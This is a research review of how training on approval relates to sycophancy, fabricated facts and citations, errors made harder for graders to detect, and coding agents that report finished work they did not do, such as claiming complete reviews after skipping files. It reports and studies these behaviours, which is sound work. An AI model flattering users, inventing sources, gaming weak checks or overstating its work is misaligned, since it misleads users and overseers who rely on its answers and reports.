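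Confidence complicates these comparisons because an answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by more than the answer's lead over the alternative. A shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Yao and colleagues found that training after the base stage greatly increased these leads, so a released model may change fewer answers than its base model even if a user's claim shifts its log-odds just as much. The extra confidence also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

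Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. They wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question and then had the user disagree. Most models already gave in to the user before supervised fine-tuning, which fits poorly with the finding that base models do not. Changes in how developers make base models may partly explain the discrepancy. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra share of verdicts that flipped when the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. Such a base model has already been trained on examples of people giving instructions, even though nobody has rated its answers.

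Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average rates of sycophancy gave in to users on different questions, and that this pattern formed mostly after pretraining. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model is sycophantic on without changing its average rate much.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared the training stages of three open models. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one, and the opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view. The social test covers advice that validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem. All figures are percentages.

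| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
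| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. This ratio overstates a little how much of the bias was present before preference training, because a model with no bias would score 50% on the opinion test. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's opinion score after supervised fine-tuning was 83% of its score after preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

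These results are evidence against preference training as the main source of flattery and agreement in these models, but they do not rule out an influence from human approval. Stronger models that had been trained on preferences wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the influence of approval could have entered through this data and that they cannot trace it. All three models are also small compared with leading commercial systems, whose makers do not release the intermediate checkpoints that such a study needs.

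*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that preference training can itself cause sycophancy. When challenged on questions it had first answered correctly, OLMo 3 7B gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. For part of the preference data, OLMo's developers had automatically labelled answers from Qwen3-32B as better than answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

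The labels clearly caused the change, yet no grader had rewarded flattery. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones, and when exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, graders preferred it only 10.6% of the time. But of the two models that wrote the answers, the large one gave way under pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and training passed on this difference through answers that looked neutral. A rise in sycophancy during preference training therefore does not by itself show that the model has exploited human approval.

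The size of the effect also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on maths and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals, and measured a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage. The model was already giving way 60.5% of the time before preference training. Both studies found that the released version of Tülu 3 gave way less often after preference training.

### Do people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own?

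People who rate answers to their own questions have reason to reward agreement, because it feels supportive and matches what they already believe. If that belief is false, a different rater may not share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This is the case in deployed products, where thumbs-up clicks come from the people who asked.

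No one appears to have tested the conjecture directly. A test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same answers, then train a separate model on each group's ratings. The crowd workers in the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues were all rating other people's conversations, so their ratings may understate how often a mistaken user would prefer agreement.

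The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who compared datasets. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and participants. Across all claims, the margin was slightly larger in the Anthropic dataset than in Chatbot Arena. The Anthropic dataset used paid workers, who were asked to judge as if they had written the requests.

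People often favour flattery in their own conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. This preference seems to have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), users found an already sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable when it was prompted to be more sycophantic. Neither experiment had outsiders judge the same conversations, so neither can show whether users judge flattery differently because they wrote the prompts.

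### How sycophantic are current models?

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran several short sycophancy tests on three recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano. Nearly every measured rate was 0%, which the paper attributes to the tests having become too easy. In a sample of ten prompts about personal conflicts in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, Haiku 4.5 still accepted the user's framing half the time. Ten prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast shows how much measured sycophancy depends on the choice of test.

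Language models' advice still leans towards what the user already wants. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 30 kinds of decision, including investing and giving money away, and found that their baseline assistant offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. They then sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the baseline, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

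A company's newer models can also be more sycophantic than its older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0, where higher is worse. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small, and 3.0 was not measurably better than 2.0.

The information a product gives the model about its user can also affect sycophancy. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, while a long, impersonal text slightly reduced it. An assistant that stores information about its users may therefore be more sycophantic in daily use than the same model in a laboratory test, even without further training.

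## Does human feedback teach models to invent facts and sources?

Fabrication, which many researchers call hallucination, means stating an invented fact, quotation, source or completed action as real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. Other fabrications do more damage, such as the non-existent cases that lawyers have cited in court filings.

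Language models may invent facts and sources for three main reasons. The model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly and produce something plausible instead. Tests and automatic rewards may give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know". Human graders may approve answers that look well supported without checking the support. Only the last reason would make fabrication a result of human feedback, but more than one can apply to the same model. A lack of knowledge explains why a model can't give the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of "I don't know".

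### Facts that a base model cannot learn

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would fabricate even if its training text contained no errors. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half wrong, and sort them by accepting any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They prove that:

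error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and is usually small for a base model. The fraction is often small too. For example, a question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which let a model learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. But a stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from the other 364 and will also write wrong dates. For arbitrary facts like these, the share that appear exactly once in the training data gives an approximate lower limit on the error rate. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts in a sample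 appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This account explains invented references less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper, that web pages, CVs and other papers usually mention a publication many times. Few references should therefore be one-off facts, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

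Models still seem to fabricate more references on less familiar topics. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28–29% on less well-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points. With a penalty of L points, guessing scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L).

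| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Scoring this way can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

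The same scoring can discourage a developer from fixing the problem. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer who ranked the two versions by accuracy would reject the more reliable one. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the abstention step, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

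Benchmarks influence which models developers choose and release, but an automatic check used as a training reward more directly encourages guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards for factual questions. Training quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero when wrong answers and abstentions earned the same low score, but the model continued to abstain on some questions when abstentions scored higher than wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) also found that a plain right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention and led to many fabrications.

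Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. The training method in *KARL* compares several attempts at the same question. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions always score higher, so the model learns to abstain more. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all score the same, so the model has no difference to learn from and may keep abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically.

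These experiments show that a reward can teach a model to guess. But the rewards came from automatic checks against known answers, so the experiments cannot show whether human approval does the same.

### How often would graders have to check?

Human graders can approve a wrong answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an approved answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0. Graders catch and reject 10% of fabricated answers and approve the rest, but they approve an honest "I don't know" only 40% of the time. A model that doesn't know the answer then scores 0.9 on average by fabricating one and 0.4 by admitting ignorance. Graders would have to catch more than 60% of fabricated answers for admitting ignorance to score higher.

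With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 (β = 10), this gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of fabrication by exp(10 × 0.5), or about 148, according to the reweighting formula. A model that fabricated on 1% of such questions before training would fabricate on about 60% in the ideal solution.

Graders must check even more often if the model is sometimes right. If an attempted answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and graders approve every correct answer and catch 60% of the wrong ones, an attempt still earns an average reward of 0.58. Graders would have to catch about 86% of wrong answers before "I don't know" became the better choice.

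The percentages in this example are invented, and real ones must vary with the subject and the grader. Most people can recognise a famous misconception, but checking an obscure reference takes time and access to the right library. This may be why human feedback can reduce some falsehoods while encouraging others. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and related methods have reduced models' errors about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

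There is some evidence that people are less likely to accept answers that express honest uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) used a model's own uncertainty to decide which of its responses to hedge. People accepted 49% of the correct responses that received an unnecessary hedge, compared with 87% of such responses in the version without hedges, but overall differences between the two versions were not statistically significant. When only wrong responses carried hedges, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%, with no clear change for correct ones. Well-placed hedges can therefore help people reject wrong answers, but a model that hedges imperfectly may lose approval for correct ones.

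The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favoured unhedged wrong answers and also penalised hedges on correct ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking out correct answers by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with these reward models could therefore score higher by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers were correct. The test does not show whether this bias came from human choices or from the reward models' own errors.

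Made-up evidence in a model's answer can also mislead graders, as the next section describes. None of this establishes how much of the fabrication in released models comes from training on human approval.

### Confidence before and after training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Among answers given with 70% confidence, for example, about 70% should be right. Confidence can mean either the probability the model assigns to an answer or how sure it says it is.

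By the first measure, base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used the second measure to compare models before and after RLHF. The models' stated confidence varied widely after supervised fine-tuning alone, but after preference training it clustered near the top of the scale and the models were more overconfident.

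Calibration does not prevent fabrication, however. A base model that gives every date an equal chance is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but if it has to name a date, it will nearly always be wrong. The reader sees the date but not its 1-in-365 probability. A loss of calibration during training is therefore evidence of growing overconfidence, but it does not measure how much more the model fabricates.

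More recent research confirms that training after the base stage tends to harm calibration, but disagrees on which step is responsible. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that both instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers) and RLHF harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. *BaseCal* (2026) also associates both stages with overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes, and finds that models are overconfident when they assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

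Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a small Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and gave it further supervised fine-tuning on its own correct reasoning, which restored much of its calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with a range of rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness tended to be the most overconfident.

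Based on these results, human approval may be one cause of invented facts and sources, but it is not the only one. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model overconfident before anyone has rated its answers, and a reward based on correctness can do the same without any human grader.

### A direct test with citations

A citation is a useful test case because it either refers to a real work or does not, and few graders look it up. Better access to sources does not remove the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites earlier research in which legal research tools that search a case-law database still hallucinated 17–33% of the time.

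Naboulsi tested whether training encourages models to invent citations in a preregistered study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any model's answers. The study used 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works, 100 were about real but obscure ones, and 100 were about works that do not exist, for which any citation would be false.

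Twelve open checkpoints answered every question. They came from three families: Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, both built on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each family had a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training and a final release. Naboulsi calls all but the base model "post-trained".

Each question came with four prompts. One gave no further instruction, one asked for at least two academic citations, and one said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The last asked for an answer about as long as the citation prompt would produce, but did not mention sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked these against databases, then used an AI judge with web search to check every citation the databases had not confirmed.

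Changing the prompt but not the model gave the clearest result. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| Models | No further instruction | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The change was therefore 47.8 percentage points larger in post-trained models than in base models, and the pattern held in all three fields. Answer length does not explain the result, even though longer answers have more room for citations. When the prompt asked only for a longer answer, post-trained models fabricated about 45% of the time, roughly 28 points less than when it asked for citations.

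Fabrication also rose through the stages of training. On questions about obscure works, the average fabrication rate across the prompts was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for the final releases.

These rates are approximate. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the checking process found 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of those it labelled fabricated actually were. Naboulsi did the hand-checking alone. Partway through the study, the AI judge also became more likely to label citations as fabricated, although Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Before a correction to the checking process, the rise in post-trained models was from 31.7% to 57.2%, a smaller but still large increase.

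Naboulsi later added three checkpoints. The rise in post-trained models barely changed, with the fabrication rate going from 35.2% to 74.9% when they were asked for citations. The fall in base models mostly disappeared, because the Qwen2.5 72B base model's rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in a post-trained model. Naboulsi does not know why.

### Is the reward responsible?

Some of the findings fit the explanation that human feedback rewards fabrication. Naboulsi built an automatic judge that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format, and not whether the works existed. In pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it chose the final release's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure dropped to 52%, close to chance. A grader who likes to see sources and never checks them could therefore favour models that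 fabricate more, because they cite more. But the judge's choices do not show what graders rewarded when developers trained Tülu 3 or OLMo 2.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. He expected fabrication to rise most steeply on obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the difference between obscure and well-known works was too small to distinguish from random variation. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detection was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure works than for well-known ones.

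This is evidence against the idea that training encourages fabrication especially on hard questions. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training rewards citing sources in general. A grader who never checks citations has no reason to treat a citation to an obscure work differently from any other, so a general reward for citations could increase fabrication on every kind of question.

The timing of the increase in fabrication is a bigger problem for the reward explanation. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning, and 17 times higher both after preference training and in the final release. Measured in log-odds, about four-fifths of the increase came before any stage that used a reward. As with sycophancy, human approval could have influenced the models earlier, if their fine-tuning examples were written by models already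 trained on preferences. Naboulsi's experiment cannot show whether this happened.

The base models' low fabrication rates are also misleading. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, compared with 76% for its final release. The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for sources. They produced few fabrications because they did not follow the prompt, so their low rates are not evidence of greater honesty or care.

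Instruction-following alone could explain most of the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to do what the user asks. If the user asks for two citations and the model cannot produce two real ones, it may comply by inventing them, even if no reward favoured invented citations. The results from the other prompts also fit this explanation. Across all models, 68% of answers contained a citation when the prompt gave no further instruction, but only 32% did when the models were told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

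Part of the effect comes from citing more, since an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28. The adjustment does not cleanly separate the effect of citing more from the rest, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

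Lack of knowledge does not fully explain fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of Tülu 3 8B, the numbers the model computes as it writes. Given one real and one fabricated citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier gave the fabricated one the higher fabrication score about 89% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that could have helped the model avoid some fabrications. This does not show that the model knew which citations were false or tried to deceive anyone.

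### An experiment that would decide it

Naboulsi concludes that researchers would have to change the reward during training to show whether it causes fabrication. Some existing experiments come close to this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded answers only if they passed a check against retrieved documents. This reduced fabrication, although a model trained with a weak KL penalty exploited the reward by giving overly short answers. The result shows that checking can help, but not that unchecked human approval caused the problem. In another experiment, training on simulated users' ratings led a model to give false booking confirmations, which are a different kind of fabrication from invented sources.

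To settle the question, researchers could take several copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning and train them on the same prompts for the same length of time. For one copy, graders would see the references in each answer but have no time to check them. For another, graders would see answers with the references hidden, so that citations could not affect their approval. For the remaining copies, graders would check the references in 30%, 60% or 90% of answers, depending on the copy, and reject any answer in which they found a fabricated one. The researchers would then ask every copy for sources and test how well it follows unrelated instructions.

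If models learn to fabricate because graders approve sources without checking them, the copy whose graders saw the references should invent more of them than the copy whose graders did not. Fabrication should also fall as graders check more answers. If instruction-following is the cause, the two copies should fabricate about equally often, provided that they follow other instructions equally well. If a copy still invented references when graders checked 90% of answers, it probably could not tell which of its references were real, which would suggest that missing knowledge is the cause.

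## Can a model learn to make its mistakes harder to find?

Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up. Other mistakes are harder to catch, even for a careful grader. A model may write a program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones, or quote the right document but draw the wrong conclusion from it. We call a mistake a hidden error if its presentation makes a grader unlikely to notice it.

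Training on approval can make hidden errors more common. Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time, makes an obvious mistake 40% of the time and makes a hidden error 10% of the time. Graders approve the correct answers and the hidden errors (a reward of 1) and reject the obvious mistakes (a reward of 0). At β = 2, the reweighting formula gives:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
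| Correct answers | 50% | 76% |
| Obvious mistakes | 40% | 8% |
| Hidden errors | 10% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 65% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that graders accept as right, more than triples here because training mainly removes the mistakes that people catch. But the model also becomes much more accurate, so most users would be better off. The more worrying possibility is that people become easier to fool while the answers don't improve.

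### Training a model and then testing people

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with real evaluators to test whether training makes a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right. They call this outcome unintended sophistry.

They used two models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote short programs. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

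The reading model went through reinforcement learning twice, each time from the same starting point but with a different reward model. One reward model was task-specific and had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, while the other was general and had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming model had no reward model and was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

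Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, or judged the same question twice.

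| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so a developer who tracked only approval would have recorded progress that wasn't real. The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted wrong answers 59% more often than before and misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

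Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on a different, trickier set of questions. On the reading questions, evaluators also more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer.

### How the errors got past the evaluators

The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the evidence became more convincing. Before training, it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen answer. When asked what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would achieve, both versions of the model chose the wrong answer. The earlier version offered only general remarks about publishing costs, while the trained version presented what looked like quotations, with named researchers and sums in billions of dollars. An evaluator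 wrote of the trained version's answer, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

Training also made the arguments more consistent. In one case the earlier model switched from defending answer A to defending answer B, which alerted the evaluator, while the trained model defended the same wrong answer throughout. Other arguments contained subtler causal errors, or used real quotations that did not support the conclusion. Checking these quotations against the passage doesn't expose the error, because the passage does contain them.

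The programs changed in a different way. Evaluators often began by looking for lines likely to crash in unusual cases, such as code that reads past the end of a list. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk selling 25-rouble tickets could always give change. The earlier model's program looked back at the two previous customers' banknotes without checking that there were two previous customers, and the evaluator spotted this easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

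The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and more branching paths. In another example, the earlier model's program put its main decision in a separate function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the mistake. That program often failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow its logic relied on tests instead, and the program passed them all.

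The program that convinced people passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem, while the program they rejected passed 58.3%. If an evaluator had drawn three tests at random from the full set, the worse program would have passed all three only about 2% of the time (0.268³). But evaluators wrote much simpler tests, and training had rewarded passing simple tests. The model had never seen the evaluators' own tests, so it had learned something about simple tests in general. Its misleading programs weren't always worse than the earlier model's. In another pair, the trained model's program passed 44.7% of the full set and the earlier model's passed 34.2%, but only the earlier model's program failed an evaluator's test.

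### Was the flawed reward responsible?

The evaluators' higher error rate on the trained models' answers does not seem to come from lower effort. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

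Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded true correctness. The reading model earned reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than they had with the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong answers more convincing. The comparison is cleaner for programs than for reading, because the reading control ignored the quality of the argument. The model had no reason to argue well for any answer, right or wrong, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

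Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task saw the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could judge whether the argument sounded good but not whether it was true. The model being trained saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

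A model in that position can still learn to sound right, though it can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The control could not have revealed that the passage was missing from the reward model's input, because it used an answer key, which can mark a choice without the passage.

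Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 50% in the original experiment, the same as guessing, to about 70%.

To see which change mattered, they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy dropped back to near chance, so the model needed the full passages to learn the task. But even with the shortened passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text, and may not appear in other set-ups.

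The original researchers replied that they had left out the passage deliberately, because real graders often have no time to check a long document and the reward was meant to imitate them. They added that many training pipelines shorten long texts. Chandna and colleagues, who printed the reply with their critique, answered that the paper had never mentioned these choices, and that in the earlier research it drew on, judges without the passage at least had a tool that verified quotations.

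The critique did not repeat the human study, so the measured rise in false positives stands. The trained models' arguments fooled more people, including people who had the passage. However, the best explanation for that rise has changed. The reading experiments show what can happen when a reward does not distinguish true answers from plausible ones, which is a narrower finding than the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It applies to a user who asks for a summary of a long contract and clicks thumbs-up without opening the contract, but much less to an annotator who has read the contract and has time to compare the two.

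The programming result holds up better. Training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The result's main weakness as evidence about human feedback is that the reward did not use human preferences.

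All three experiments also used models that are small by current standards, and evaluators had only minutes. More time or expertise might have exposed many of the errors, but the study gives no estimate of how much more would have been enough.

### When the reward is being believed

Later experiments have rewarded persuasion more directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to shift a listener's beliefs, with no reward for honesty. The models became more persuasive, largely by making things up. In games with a stubborn listener, based on Old Bailey court cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

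By the end of training, the models used false information more often against a stubborn listener (a rate of nearly 1.0) than against a neutral one (0.73). A grader who demands more evidence but cannot check it may therefore encourage more fabrication. However, the models were rewarded for the listener's belief, a more extreme target than the approval that chatbot developers use.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) applied RLHF to an assistant and measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating. All four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common in a set of marketplace conversations. Approval and misleading language rose together, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but an answer did not have to be outright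 false to mislead.

### Coding agents that overstate what they finished

Unfinished work is often the easiest mistake for a coding agent to hide. An agent may edit dozens of files over several hours and then write a short report. A programmer or grader who reads only the report cannot see the steps behind it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled 435 reports from records of real programming sessions, at most one per session, and compared every checkable claim with what the agent had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

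They separately classified 339 claims that an agent withdrew after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. One user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist in time, but the code threw away every instruction it was supposed to run because each began with a comment. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

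The edits and passing tests in these cases were real, which made the reports more believable. Users had noticed something wrong with all 339 of these claims, so we can't learn from them what the best-hidden errors look like. The 37% figure does not have this problem, because Yang and colleagues checked the sampled reports whether or not anyone had complained.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They planted a few serious defects in sets of 100 to several hundred files, such as the code of a billing service, and asked agents to review each set. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it, then compared the agent's report with the list of files it had opened.

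| What happened | Share of 1,140 reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

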